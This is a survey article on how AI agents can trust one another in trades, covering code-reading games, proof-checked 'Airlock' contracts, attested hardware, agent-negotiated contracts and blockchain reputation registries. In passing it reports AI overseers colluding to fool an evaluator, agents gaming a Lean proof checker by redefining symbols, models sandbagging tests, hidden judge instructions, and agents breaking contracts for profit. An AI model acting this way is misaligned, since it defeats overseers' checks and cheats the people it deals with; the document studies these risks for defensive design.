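Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of a game and could read its opponent's code. The agents then saw the results and each other's code and rewrote their programs, for a total of ten versions. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. They ran ten trials with the prisoner's dilemma and ten with the Coin Game, in which players on a grid can take coins that belong to their opponent.

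The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but didn't score much higher than them. The honest agents lost a few points to the other types. All three types generally did best against honest opponents.

It is unclear how much reading the code contributed to the cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and closer to tit for tat, which responds only to past moves. Each program played ten rounds in a row, so ordinary reciprocity could explain much of the cooperation, but reciprocity wouldn't help in a single sale.

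Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to calculate what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could end up all honest or all deceptive. In the Coin Game, the agents that only maximised their score took over regardless of the starting mix. Open code therefore didn't reliably favour honest agents.

### Strategies in plain English

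If a language model has to interpret the code anyway, the agents could exchange descriptions of their strategies instead. Glass tested this with nine short documents, about 500 words in total. In each round, one player could either share an endowment of 60 equally or take all of it, and that player's strategy could depend on the other player's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both documents and decided what the dividing player's strategy required. Every strategy played both roles against every other strategy and against itself.

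| Strategy | Rule when dividing the money | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with anyone who would share with Mirror | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, unless they are overly generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

The other four strategies, all conditional, scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry are both willing to cooperate and both punish cheats, but they took from each other because they treat Generous differently. Cooperation coalition exploits Generous, while Chivalry protects it.

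Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions and disagreed only on borderline cases. This is encouraging for agents that use different models, but these documents were short and described simple rules. A hostile counterparty could write a document that different models interpret differently, or hide instructions to the judge in it.

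When Mirror meets itself, the rule is satisfied whether both copies share or both take, since each only has to do what the other does. The judge chose sharing. The result here depends on how the model reads the author's intention, whereas in the FairBot argument the code determines it. The judge also made every decision itself, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another. Two strangers would need a judge they both trust, or a way to show that each follows its own document.

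The scores depend on Glass's logarithmic scale for money, which counts two players with 30 each as better off in total than one with 60 and one with nothing. If money counted at face value, sharing would create no joint gain, and Selfish could do as well as the best conditional strategies. The dataset deal doesn't have this problem because trade creates a gain of 90 in money.

### How much each agent has to see

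In practice, A may know only which company made B, or how B responded to some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues studied how much information is enough, using a prisoner's dilemma and a library of eight programs, including FairBot with a proof limit.

When the programs could see each other completely, full cooperation and universal cheating were both equilibria. In a third type of equilibrium, the programs cooperated 11 times in 18. In simulations where more successful programs became more common, every population ended up cooperating fully. With a larger library of ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations did.

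They then gave each program only a signal, which was a set of probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing. A program cooperated if the chance of facing one it would cooperate with was high enough. When programs required a chance of at least 80 per cent and the signal was about how the others behave, every program cheated in every equilibrium if the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only a 50 per cent chance could cooperate fully once the signal removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty, while programs that required certainty needed it to remove all of the uncertainty.

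The sharp threshold may not hold in real markets. Here everyone knew the eight possible programs, but in a real market A would have to consider any program that B's owner might write. Still, the results suggest that agents willing to accept some risk could cooperate without seeing all of each other's code.

### Is this the program that will run?

If B shows A FairBot but runs a program that never delivers, A pays and gets nothing. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. If each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, and neither chooses its program at random, the only possible equilibrium results are those of the original game, in which neither side reads the other's code. For the dataset deal, that means no trade. The proof is that B can switch to a program that looks the same to A but cheats. A's response stays the same, so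 B gains by cheating, and the same argument applies to A.

A signed copy or hash of B's code identifies the text that B published, but it doesn't show that B's computer is running that program. A could ask for hardware proof of which program is running.

Two programs that have decided to trade still need a fair way to exchange the money and the file. Tennenholtz's model avoids this problem by assuming a shared machine that runs both programs. If that machine also carries out their decisions, it counts as a third party under the fair exchange theorems. It would also need a way to check the file.

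### When the program is a neural network

Most of the programs in these studies are a few lines long, while an agent built on a language model has billions of numerical parameters. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that another agent cannot interpret these parameters, and that passing one network's parameters to another would require too much computing power to be practical. There is also no general method for determining what an arbitrary program will do.

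A could run B's model instead of trying to understand it. But B's owner would have to give A a copy, and most AI companies would refuse. If A can only send test questions, B can behave well on those and cheat elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter cheating only if the agent can't distinguish them from real deals. A simulation has the same weakness if B's model can tell that the simulated payment isn't real.

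Lin and colleagues propose that agents act through short, readable programs. One agent's language model writes a program, and the other agent's model reads it and writes a response. They report that this works in several coordination games and in a grid game where players gather food together. The players in these games have much less reason to cheat each other than a buyer and a seller do.

For the dataset deal, B's language model could negotiate the terms and leave the final decision to a twenty-line program, so that A would need to read only those twenty lines. This could work if the decision depends on facts the program can check, such as whether A has locked up the money. But if the program calls B's language model to decide whether to deliver, A still has to trust the model.

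### Exploitation and collusion

Open code can reveal an agent's bargaining position. If A's program accepts any price up to 150, B can read this and ask for 149. A should therefore show B only a program that accepts a fixed price, and keep its valuation elsewhere.

An agent's code can also reveal a weakness in how it judges others. One program in Duclaux and colleagues' library kept the deal with any program that would keep it with an unconditional cooperator. Another program passed this test and then cheated the first one. FairBot avoids this mistake because it checks how the other program will treat FairBot itself. Its owner can safely publish it first, because no program written in response can take advantage of it.

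The same openness can help agents cooperate against people. Suppose B and a rival seller could both charge 140 for the dataset, but either could win A's business by charging less. If they can read each other's programs, each can commit to charging 140 as long as the other does, and A pays 40 more.

Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. Oversight fails if these systems cooperate by covering for each other, and in the experiments greater transparency made cooperation easier to sustain. The paper cites reports of an incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. The paper doesn't establish that reading each other's code caused this behavior, but designers could still limit what such systems learn about each other as a precaution.

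In a market, the same limit would also prevent A and B from checking each other. Operators could instead let a buyer and a seller read each other's programs while hiding them from competitors, but this would be hard to enforce because B can always send its own program to a competitor.

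## Contracts enforced by a machine both sides can check

An agent built on a neural network is too complicated for its counterparty to read, but the counterparty can still require that everything the agent does be checked. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a machine between the agent and the outside world that carries out an action only if the agent proves that the action complies with the contract. The design aims to make a breach impossible rather than just expensive, as deposits do.

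1. **Signing.** The parties sign a contract in a formal language. It lists clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal and usually a deadline.
2. **Custody.** Both parties check that the machine, called the Airlock, is running the published software. The Airlock then takes custody of the money and documents that the contract covers.
3. **Work.** The agent doing the job runs inside the Airlock. It can affect the outside world only through the tools that the contract names, such as one that books hotels.
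4. **Proof.** Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it submits a proof that the clauses will continue to hold. If the proof is correct, the Airlock uses the tool. If not, nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.
5. **Ending.** If the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays the agent's owner. Otherwise it ends the contract by the deadline and refunds the client.

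The proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a mathematical argument. The agent or a separate helper system finds each proof, which is the hard part, and the Airlock only checks it.

### A travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book hotels for three nights and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
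- The passport may go only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee, which is separate from the travel budget. A language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels from photos and reviews. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that keeps trying to misbehave:

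| What the agent tries | What the Airlock does |
|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Refuses, because the hotel has no rating |
| Get a rating for the Belvedere | Records a rating of 5 |
| Ask again, hoping for a better one | Returns the same 5 |
| Book Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros | Makes the booking |
| Send the passport to an address in a malicious email | Refuses, because the address isn't approved |
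| Collect the fee while the visa is pending | Refuses |
| Collect the fee with all nights booked and the visa granted | Pays the agency without asking the family |

The Airlock refuses both requests because the agent can't prove a false statement. It doesn't have to classify the commission as a conflict of interest or the email as an attack.

But the three clauses don't stop the agent from booking three hotels for the same night, or from committing all 2,000 euros before the consulate refuses the visa. The family would get its 300 back but might still owe the hotels. A better contract would require free cancellation until the visa arrives.

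### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock writes the statement that the agent must prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. It uses a description of each tool that covers every result the tool might have, including errors and partial results. Write *C* for the clauses and *v* for what the agent can see. The agent must prove that

in every situation that matches *v* and satisfies *C*, every result that the tool's description allows also satisfies *C*.

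After the Aurora booking, the agent can prove this for another booking of up to 1,100 euros at a hotel with a high enough rating, but not for one of 1,101 euros. The description must also allow at least one result. Otherwise the agent could request something the description doesn't cover, and the statement would be true only because there were no results to check.

Ordinary permission rules often forbid more than they need to. A cap of 600 euros a night would keep the family within its budget, but it would rule out spending 900 on the first night and 500 on each of the other two, even though the total of 1,900 also fits. With proofs, the agent can choose any combination within the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues show that every safe rule using the same information must also forbid any action that fails their test.

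The situation can change while the agent prepares a proof, so the Airlock keeps taking new readings. Each request specifies how many readings the Airlock may take before the action, and the proof must cover anything that could change during that time.

The Airlock can also intervene on its own at each step, since a contract can fail because nobody acts. Suppose an agent runs computing jobs that cost 2 a minute on a budget of 100, and stopping them takes up to 5 minutes. The Airlock must reserve 10 for the shutdown. If it checks once a minute, it can let the jobs run for another minute only if the bill is at most 88.

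### Commitment and completion

Under the first main theorem, which concerns commitment, the clauses hold at every instant from the contract's start to its end, whatever the agent requests. The contract can start only in a situation that satisfies the clauses. Every later step begins in such a situation and has an accepted proof that the step stays within the clauses. The Airlock's own interventions also need a proof, but only once, before the contract starts.

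The second theorem is that a contract in the standard form can end in only three ways: it never starts because its starting conditions aren't met, it pays out when the goal holds, or the Airlock terminates it for an agreed reason. If the contract has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then.

Neither theorem guarantees that the job gets done. The agent may do nothing, fail to find a proof or find every hotel full. The Airlock may also order a payment that the bank doesn't complete.

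Ciliberto and colleagues have published the formal definitions and proofs in Lean, which has checked them. This makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but the theorems still depend on assumptions about the real system that Lean can't check, for example that a hotel will honour a booking.

It is also unclear how practical the system is, since the paper leaves measurements for later work. The proofs in the travel example mostly involve simple arithmetic or looking up a recorded value, and Lean's existing tools can do much of this automatically. More ambitious contracts may need proofs that take too long to find, which would make the agent useless, though still safe.

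### Mistakes in the checker and the descriptions

Neither side can rely on these contracts if the proof checker accepts false proofs. A proof checker's logical core is small, and many people have examined Lean's, but an attacker can also target the software around it. For instance, a submission could redefine a symbol so that the statement to prove becomes trivial. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have already exploited a Lean submission system this way.

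The Airlock can avoid this by building the statement in the core's language, where the agent's notation has no effect. It can also require several independent checkers to accept each proof, so that a false proof gets through only if all of them wrongly accept it. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes an existing tool that compares submitted Lean proofs with a separate specification. The tool guards against extra assumptions and other known tricks, and one project uses it with smart contracts that pay bounties for theorems. A proof is an unusual product because a program can check everything the buyer asked for.

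Descriptions of real services are harder to get right. To keep the family within its budget, the Airlock records each payment instruction's spending limit before asking the payment provider to issue the instruction. If the provider never charges more than the limit, total charges can't exceed the recorded total. But if the provider allows an extra 5 per cent, it could charge 945 on an instruction with a limit of 900, so the Airlock should have recorded 945. The agent's proof would still pass, because it relies on a description in which the provider never exceeds the limit.

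Similarly, the Airlock can verify that a hotel confirmation came from the booking service, but not that the hotel will hold the room. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption and what happens if it fails, possibly with deposits or insurance. A deal that prevents one kind of breach may therefore still need a penalty for another.

Much of this work is reusable. A payment tool and its proofs could serve thousands of contracts with different budgets, as long as the conditions they rely on still hold.

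### Judging the dataset

A and B could use an Airlock to trade the dataset. A deposits 100 and B deposits the file. The goal might be a table with 10,000 rows and no empty columns. Once B's agent proves that the file meets this goal, the Airlock pays B and releases the file to A. As with FairSwap, a seller could still pass the test with invented numbers.

For qualities that a formula can't measure, the parties can appoint an "expert", as the family did for its hotels. The expert may be a human or a language model with a fixed prompt. The contract treats the expert's verdict as final, and recording each verdict stops B from asking repeatedly until it gets a better one.

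This makes the judgment predictable but not necessarily correct. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a seller could write a hotel description to get a favorable judgment from the model. Cheating is even easier if B can get a copy of the model. Suppose one junk dataset in a thousand passes. B can generate thousands, test them on its copy, and submit only one that passes. The Airlock could make this less useful by picking a random sample of rows after B hands over the file, but B might still learn what kind of junk the model accepts.

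A could also send its own agent to inspect the data. Normally B wouldn't allow this, because A could read the file and then refuse to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that software, unlike people, can forget on purpose. A's agent could read the dataset inside an attested machine and decide whether to buy. If it declines, the machine deletes everything the agent saw.

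This would suit the dataset deal well, since the two sides wouldn't have to agree on a test. Schlegel and Sun analyse the idea with game theory and don't test a working system. However, even a refusal to buy reveals something about the file. A could instruct its agent to buy only if a certain company appears in the file, and learn the answer from the decision. With a hundred agents under different names, A could get answers to a hundred questions for free. B could charge a small fee for each inspection. A quick inspection also won't reveal faults that take weeks to find.

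### Who runs the Airlock?

Ciliberto and colleagues say in one place that the parties rely on an Airlock operated by "a third party they both trust", and in another that "Anyone may host an Airlock", because the parties check the software rather than its operator. Remote attestation only partly reconciles these two descriptions.

Since the Airlock's code is public, A and B know which hash the host's attestation report should contain. They also have to tie the contract to that particular running copy, or the host could show them one machine and use another. If everything matches, the host can't secretly change the rules. But it still owns the machine:

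| What the host might do | Does attestation prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Run altered software | Yes, because the hash changes |
| Read the money's keys or the passport | Mostly, though information can leak |
| Switch the machine off | No |
| Delay or block messages | No |
| Extract the processor's signing key | No, and false reports then look genuine |

Whoever hosts the machine can cheat by switching it off. Suppose the travel agency is the host. If only the Airlock can release the 300 euros, the agency can shut it down and refuse to restart it until the family meets its demands. The parties could instead put the money in a smart contract that refunds the family automatically if the Airlock has not responded by the deadline. But if the family is the host, it can then wait until the agency has done all the work, switch off the machine and collect the refund.

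The host should therefore have no stake in the deal. It has to keep the machine running, connected and physically secure, but unlike the operator of an ordinary escrow service, it doesn't need to judge anything or see the documents. So attestation greatly reduces how much A and B must trust a third party, but they still have to choose the host carefully.

Attested machines can also leak secrets while running the right program. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that use the timing of the processor's cache, its execution of instructions in advance, and the program's pattern of memory reads. Careful programming can block some of these attacks, but it takes extra work. A simpler leak occurs if the agent sends what it sees to a model on another company's servers, where that company can read it. The model could instead run inside protected hardware, for which Schlegel and Sun cite a performance loss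 of no more than 7 per cent on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

Physical attacks are more serious. Researchers with access to the hardware have broken attestation on commercial processors. An attacker who obtains a signing key can run any program and produce a report that falsely identifies it as the Airlock. A and B would see the expected hash and a valid signature.

The value of a single deal is a poor guide to whether attestation is safe enough, because a stolen key may work for many deals until the manufacturer revokes it. If an attack costs 10,000, nobody would carry it out to steal 100 from A, but a host that handles a thousand such deals could steal 100,000.

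*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes how ERC-8004, the proposed set of agent registries, reserves attestation, deposits and cryptographic proofs for high-stakes tasks. Attestation protects against most attackers better than customer ratings do. But high stakes also make a physical attack worthwhile, so attestation shouldn't be the only protection for large deals.

For a large deal, A and B could choose a host with guarded premises and no connection to either of them, or split the deal into parts. They could also keep the money in a smart contract that can only pay B or refund A, so that a host who breaks the Airlock can't simply take it. If the payment needed approval from two Airlocks with chips from different manufacturers, an attacker would have to break both, but either machine could block the deal by failing.

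### Commitments built into AI chips

States and AI companies face a larger version of the same problem. Two rival states might both want to limit the training of dangerous models, but neither will accept a limit unless it can tell whether the other is complying. Inspectors could check, but they would see valuable secrets, and the rivals may not trust the same inspectors.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report that ARIA commissioned, proposes using hardware to check compliance. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that a model used less than a certain amount of computing power in training, without revealing the exact amount or how the model works. It could also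 enforce a limit by blocking any computation that exceeds it.

If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret keys, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand attacks by states, which requires much stronger protection than current commercial processors have. They also want the design to be open source and the supply chain to be monitored, so that buyers don't have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

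These chips could also help agents with less at stake than states. A developer could let another party run its model on certain chips but not copy or change it. Agent A could test agent B's model as often as it liked, on private data, while B's owner kept the parameters secret. The tests could still miss a model trained to underperform on them, a problem Petrie and colleagues describe as open.

A commitment of this kind is only as firm as the rules for changing it. Petrie and colleagues would require regular software updates, perhaps every three months, and chips that missed one would stop working. Updates fix security flaws, but whoever controls the updates may also be able to remove the commitment. If the chip's owner controls the rules, the other side gets little assurance. The proposal therefore allows a group of states to approve changes jointly, which makes the group the trusted third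 party.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. They also doubt that the chips could easily provide assurances about weapons such as drones, since an owner could replace the chip when a conflict began.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

An enforcement machine needs a contract, and paying lawyers and programmers to write one for a dataset worth 150 would make no sense, so the agents would have to write it themselves. In Marro's project for ARIA, with Huang and La Malfa, agents did this with smart contracts. Marro says agents can negotiate in seconds what takes people months or years, and hopes to extend the method to groups of up to a thousand agents that design whole systems of cooperation. The published interview gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the agents'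 contracts were any good.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents played a game on a four-by-four board. Each agent had to pay coloured chips to cross the squares, and often needed colours that only the other agent had. An agent scored 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over. The agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing made them keep their promises. Without contracts, they broke an average of 32 per cent of these promises. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the small model Qwen-3-30B.

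The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a language model turned the agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically, and both agents had to approve it. In another, the agreement stayed in plain English, and the language model decided at each move whether it applied. On boards where each agent needed exactly two chips from the other, both reached the goal this often:

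| Type of contract | Both agents finished |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Code | 79% |
| Plain English | 46% |

The plain-English contracts did worse than no contract. They covered about as many squares as the coded ones, roughly 1.3 for each agent, so in both cases the agents usually had to make further trades. But agents with plain-English contracts made fewer offers and accepted fewer. They cited their contract as the reason for 94 per cent of their refusals, compared with 74 per cent for agents with coded contracts. They seem to have relied on agreements that didn't cover enough squares.

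Across all boards, coded contracts raised the joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where only one agent needed help, that agent got nearly all of the benefit. Its score rose by 68 per cent, while the stronger agent, which could have asked for something in return, gained nothing significant. The six models are well behind today's best, and each played only against itself. A newer model might negotiate better terms or take advantage of a weaker one.

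*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested agents on negotiating a supply contract and then carrying it out over several rounds. The agents agreed on efficient terms when conditions were predictable. Under high uncertainty, they often agreed on terms that were wasteful, impossible to meet or bad for one side, and did worse than simple rules of thumb. They also frequently broke contracts for extra profit, even when the terms were easy to keep.

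An Airlock or smart contract could prevent those breaches, but it would also enforce the bad terms, including any that a counterparty talked the agent into. An extreme opening offer may help the counterparty get such terms, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents. Mistakes in the code are also hard to fix, because the parties usually can't change a smart contract after publishing it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains, cites the attack on a fund called the DAO as an example and describes teams of agents that look for such flaws before publication.

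Ciliberto and colleagues suggest a different check, in which an assistant looks before signing for outcomes that satisfy every clause but that nobody wants, such as a flight and a hotel in different cities. For the travel contract, it might have found the three bookings for the same night. They haven't tested such an assistant, but it could be more useful to most principals than a page of formal clauses, because people can recognise a bad outcome even if they can't read code.

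Keeping a version in ordinary language also helps if a dispute reaches a court. A Ricardian contract, which Ian Grigg introduced in 1996, connects legal text to machine-readable data. In June 2026, two companies announced that their incorporated AI agents had negotiated, signed and carried out such a contract, according to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian Contract*. A single deal, announced by the companies themselves, is little evidence of how such contracts hold up in a dispute.

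Marro, Huang and La Malfa have also argued that good rules aren't enough. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), they and other colleagues found that groups of agents did better in games about shared resources and cooperation when the agents gave some weight to each other's welfare. Such agents might not book three hotels for one night just because the contract allowed it. But Wyse and colleagues argue that an agent acting for someone should put that person's interests first, and A's principal may not want an agent that pays 120 for the dataset out of kindness to B. A also can't easily tell whether B's agent cares about A's welfare or only claims to.

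## Reputation registries and scoring authorities

If buyers share a record of their deals, each can look up how a seller treated earlier buyers before buying from it. A seller that cheats one buyer can then lose the business of all the others, so even strangers who trade only once have a reason to be honest.

### What a shared record adds

Suppose a thousand buyers each need one dataset from seller B and will never come back. Each pays 100 before delivery, so B gains 60 more by keeping the money without delivering than by delivering. How much B then loses in future sales depends on how many later buyers find out that it cheated.

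| Later sales B would lose by cheating | Profit on those sales | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shared record) | 0 | Cheat |
| 1 | 40 | Cheat |
| 2 | 80 | Deliver |
| 999 | 39,960 | Deliver |

So the threat of losing two later customers is enough to keep B honest, but only if most buyers check the record. If B tries to cheat every buyer, it takes 100 from each one that doesn't check and nothing from the rest, while honest trade earns it 40 from every buyer. With many buyers, cheating pays unless more than 60 per cent of them check.

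Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model a community in which players meet at random, play a prisoner's dilemma, and can see the full history of every name. If nobody can change names, all players can cooperate by following one rule: cooperate with everyone except a player that broke the rule in the previous round. One round of punishment is enough if players stay for at least two rounds on average.

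### The price of a new name

This rule fails when players can freely take new names, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and everyone will cooperate with it again. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats. That would deter a rational cheat, but one malicious player or one mistyped command would end all cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to treat newcomers badly. An established player may cheat a newcomer with a certain probability, and the newcomer has to accept this before it gains full standing. A cheat that changes its name has to go through this again. Each player loses about half the value of one round of cooperation this way, or about 5 per cent of the total for players who stay ten rounds on average.

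Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement does noticeably better than taking from newcomers in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. As in Ghosh and Ray's model, a fresh start has to be worth less than an established position. Taking from newcomers creates this difference with the least waste, because established players keep part of what the newcomers lose.

In the dataset market, a newcomer could pay its dues by selling its first dataset for 40 instead of 100. It would lose 20 on that sale instead of earning 40, which makes a new name worth 60 less than an established one. This cancels the 60 that B gains by cheating, if B expects to stay in business and we ignore interest. But an honest seller with only one dataset to sell would stay out of the market.

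Friedman and Resnick cite a similar custom among people who traded cards for the game Magic over the internet, where the person without an established reputation had to send their card first. Because the record is shared, newcomers accept this disadvantage once for each name rather than with every new partner.

An entry fee of 60 would have the same effect as the low first price. But a seller that could gain 6,000 by cheating would need a fee of 6,000, which would keep B out of the market. Friedman and Resnick therefore prefer a name that nobody can replace. An intermediary gives each person one certificate for each market, without learning which name the person uses there:

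1. The applicant creates a new pair of keys for the market and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number.
2. The applicant signs the request with a key that is tied to their real identity.
3. The intermediary checks that this person has no certificate for the market yet, and signs the disguised key.
4. The applicant removes the disguise. The intermediary's signature remains valid for the public key underneath.

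The intermediary might still guess who is behind a name by watching which new name appears after each request, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs. A principal could get one name that all its agents share. This would make it much harder to escape a bad record, but A and B would have to trust the intermediary to check identities properly, and an owner who can set up ten companies may get ten names.

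### Ethereum's three registries

The best-known shared record for agents is ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard whose authors came from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. Its contracts have run on Ethereum since 29 January 2026, and by September they were on more than twenty ledgers, according to Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy. The standard defines three registries:

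- The **identity registry** gives each agent a numbered token. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where others can reach it.
- The **reputation registry** stores ratings. Each has a number, up to two labels such as "uptime", and an optional link to a file with details, which may include proof of payment.
- The **validation registry** would let an agent ask a named validator to check a piece of work. The validator might repeat the work with a deposit at risk, or check an attestation or a cryptographic proof, and then answer with a score from 0 to 100.

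The official deployment includes only the first two registries. The developers withdrew the validation registry, which was designed for expensive tasks, to rework it.

The rules on who can rate an agent have changed. The first draft, *ERC-8004* by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), required an agent to authorise a client to rate it when it accepted the client's task. This would have stopped strangers from attacking B's record, but B could still have authorised fake customers of its own. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept the authorisation and warned that Sybil attacks were still possible. The contracts now in use don't require authorisation. Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner and operators, and B can get around that restriction by rating itself from another wallet.

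The registry deliberately sets no official score, so agent A has to choose whose reviews to count. The standard anticipates that other services will rate the reviewers.

### What the registries contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a study from June 2026, covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch until 13 May. Its data also include the linked files, ledger fees and related x402 payments.

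| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Suspect reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing suspect reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

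Most registered agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent have no file, as do 37 per cent on Base. Owners who don't activate an agent within a day seldom do so later. Many descriptions are also copies, with the 50 most common texts covering 77 per cent of the 98,702 agents that have a usable description. Some of this is legitimate. For example, a platform called Nookplot seems to have registered 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them to different addresses. Still, the number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents A could hire.

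The ratings are worse. The researchers called a reviewer suspect if its wallet got its first money from the same source as other reviewers' wallets. A shared source doesn't prove that the wallets have one owner, since it might be an exchange they all use. But the largest groups behaved like automated programs, moving from agent to agent and leaving the same scores and labels. Among agents that still had ratings after the researchers removed the suspect ones, the suspect ratings had raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

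On each ledger, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8 per cent of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that x402 normally uses, so most of them had probably not bought anything through x402 from the agents they rated.

The numbers also can't be meaningfully averaged together. Some reviewers use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label, so a rating of 4 might be excellent or terrible. Another 730 entries on Base record revenue, with values up to about 5,000.

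### How one rating can ruin an average

The contract's summary function reports an average, and a single rating can be almost any size. To move an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to a target *t*, a cheat submits one rating of

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero.

Limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 would stop this attack, but several false ratings could still raise an agent's average. If B has ten ratings that average 80, ten false ratings of 100 would raise its average to 90 and cost less than three cents on Base. The median agent needed only one such rating to reach 90, and depending on the ledger, 68 to 88 per cent of agents could reach it with five or fewer.

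There isn't yet much money to steal through false ratings. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in x402 payments, and the average was $16.74. But even $0.70 is 259 times the cost of a false rating. The study did not establish whether manipulated scores had cost anyone money.

### Repairing the ratings

The researchers propose six changes to the standard. They haven't tested them, and a determined cheat could respond to most of them.

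| Problem | Proposed change | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder identities | One standard test of whether an agent is active, with search tools hiding the others | A cheat can set up a service that works but is useless |
| Mixed scales | A fixed unit and range for each label, and one label for overall ratings | Reviewers can lie within the range |
| Averages that are easy to move | A median or similar measure, with a limit on each reviewer's influence | A few false ratings can outvote a few honest ones |
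| No evidence of a deal | Ratings must refer to a payment or an attested task | B can pay itself |
| Cheap influence | Reviewers risk a deposit, or ratings count in proportion to payments | Somebody has to settle disputes over deposits |
| Many wallets with one owner | Treat wallets with a common funder as one reviewer | B can fund its wallets by separate routes |

Limits on each reviewer are useful, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median would help popular agents most. The average rated agent has only two ratings on Ethereum and about four on Base, so a few false ratings could still decide its score.

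Proof of payment is weaker evidence of a real deal than it looks, because a false payment history costs very little to create, as Ling and colleagues' study of x402 showed. B could send 100 to itself, attach the receipt to a perfect rating, and lose only a fraction of a cent. Records that both sides sign have the same problem when B controls both sides. To make false deals expensive, the system would have to keep part of each payment, and honest traders would pay this too.

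A could also ignore the average and count only reviewers it has a reason to trust. A separate Ethereum standard lets agents sign endorsements and denials of each other. A can look for a path of endorsements that leads to B from agents it knows. If A has denied an agent, it ignores other agents' endorsements of that agent. As with the trust map in AgentValve, no path leads from agents A knows to false names that endorse only one another, or at first to an honest newcomer.

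### When a good record makes cheating more tempting

Even an accurate reputation record can fail to deter theft. A better reputation gives an agent more to lose, but customers also trust it with more money, so it has more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) works out which effect is stronger.

In one model, an agent's reputation consists of how good its ratings are and how much history supports them, and both bring in business. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money customers have entrusted to it. If it steals, it pays a fixed cost and, in the main case, starts again under a new name with almost no reputation.

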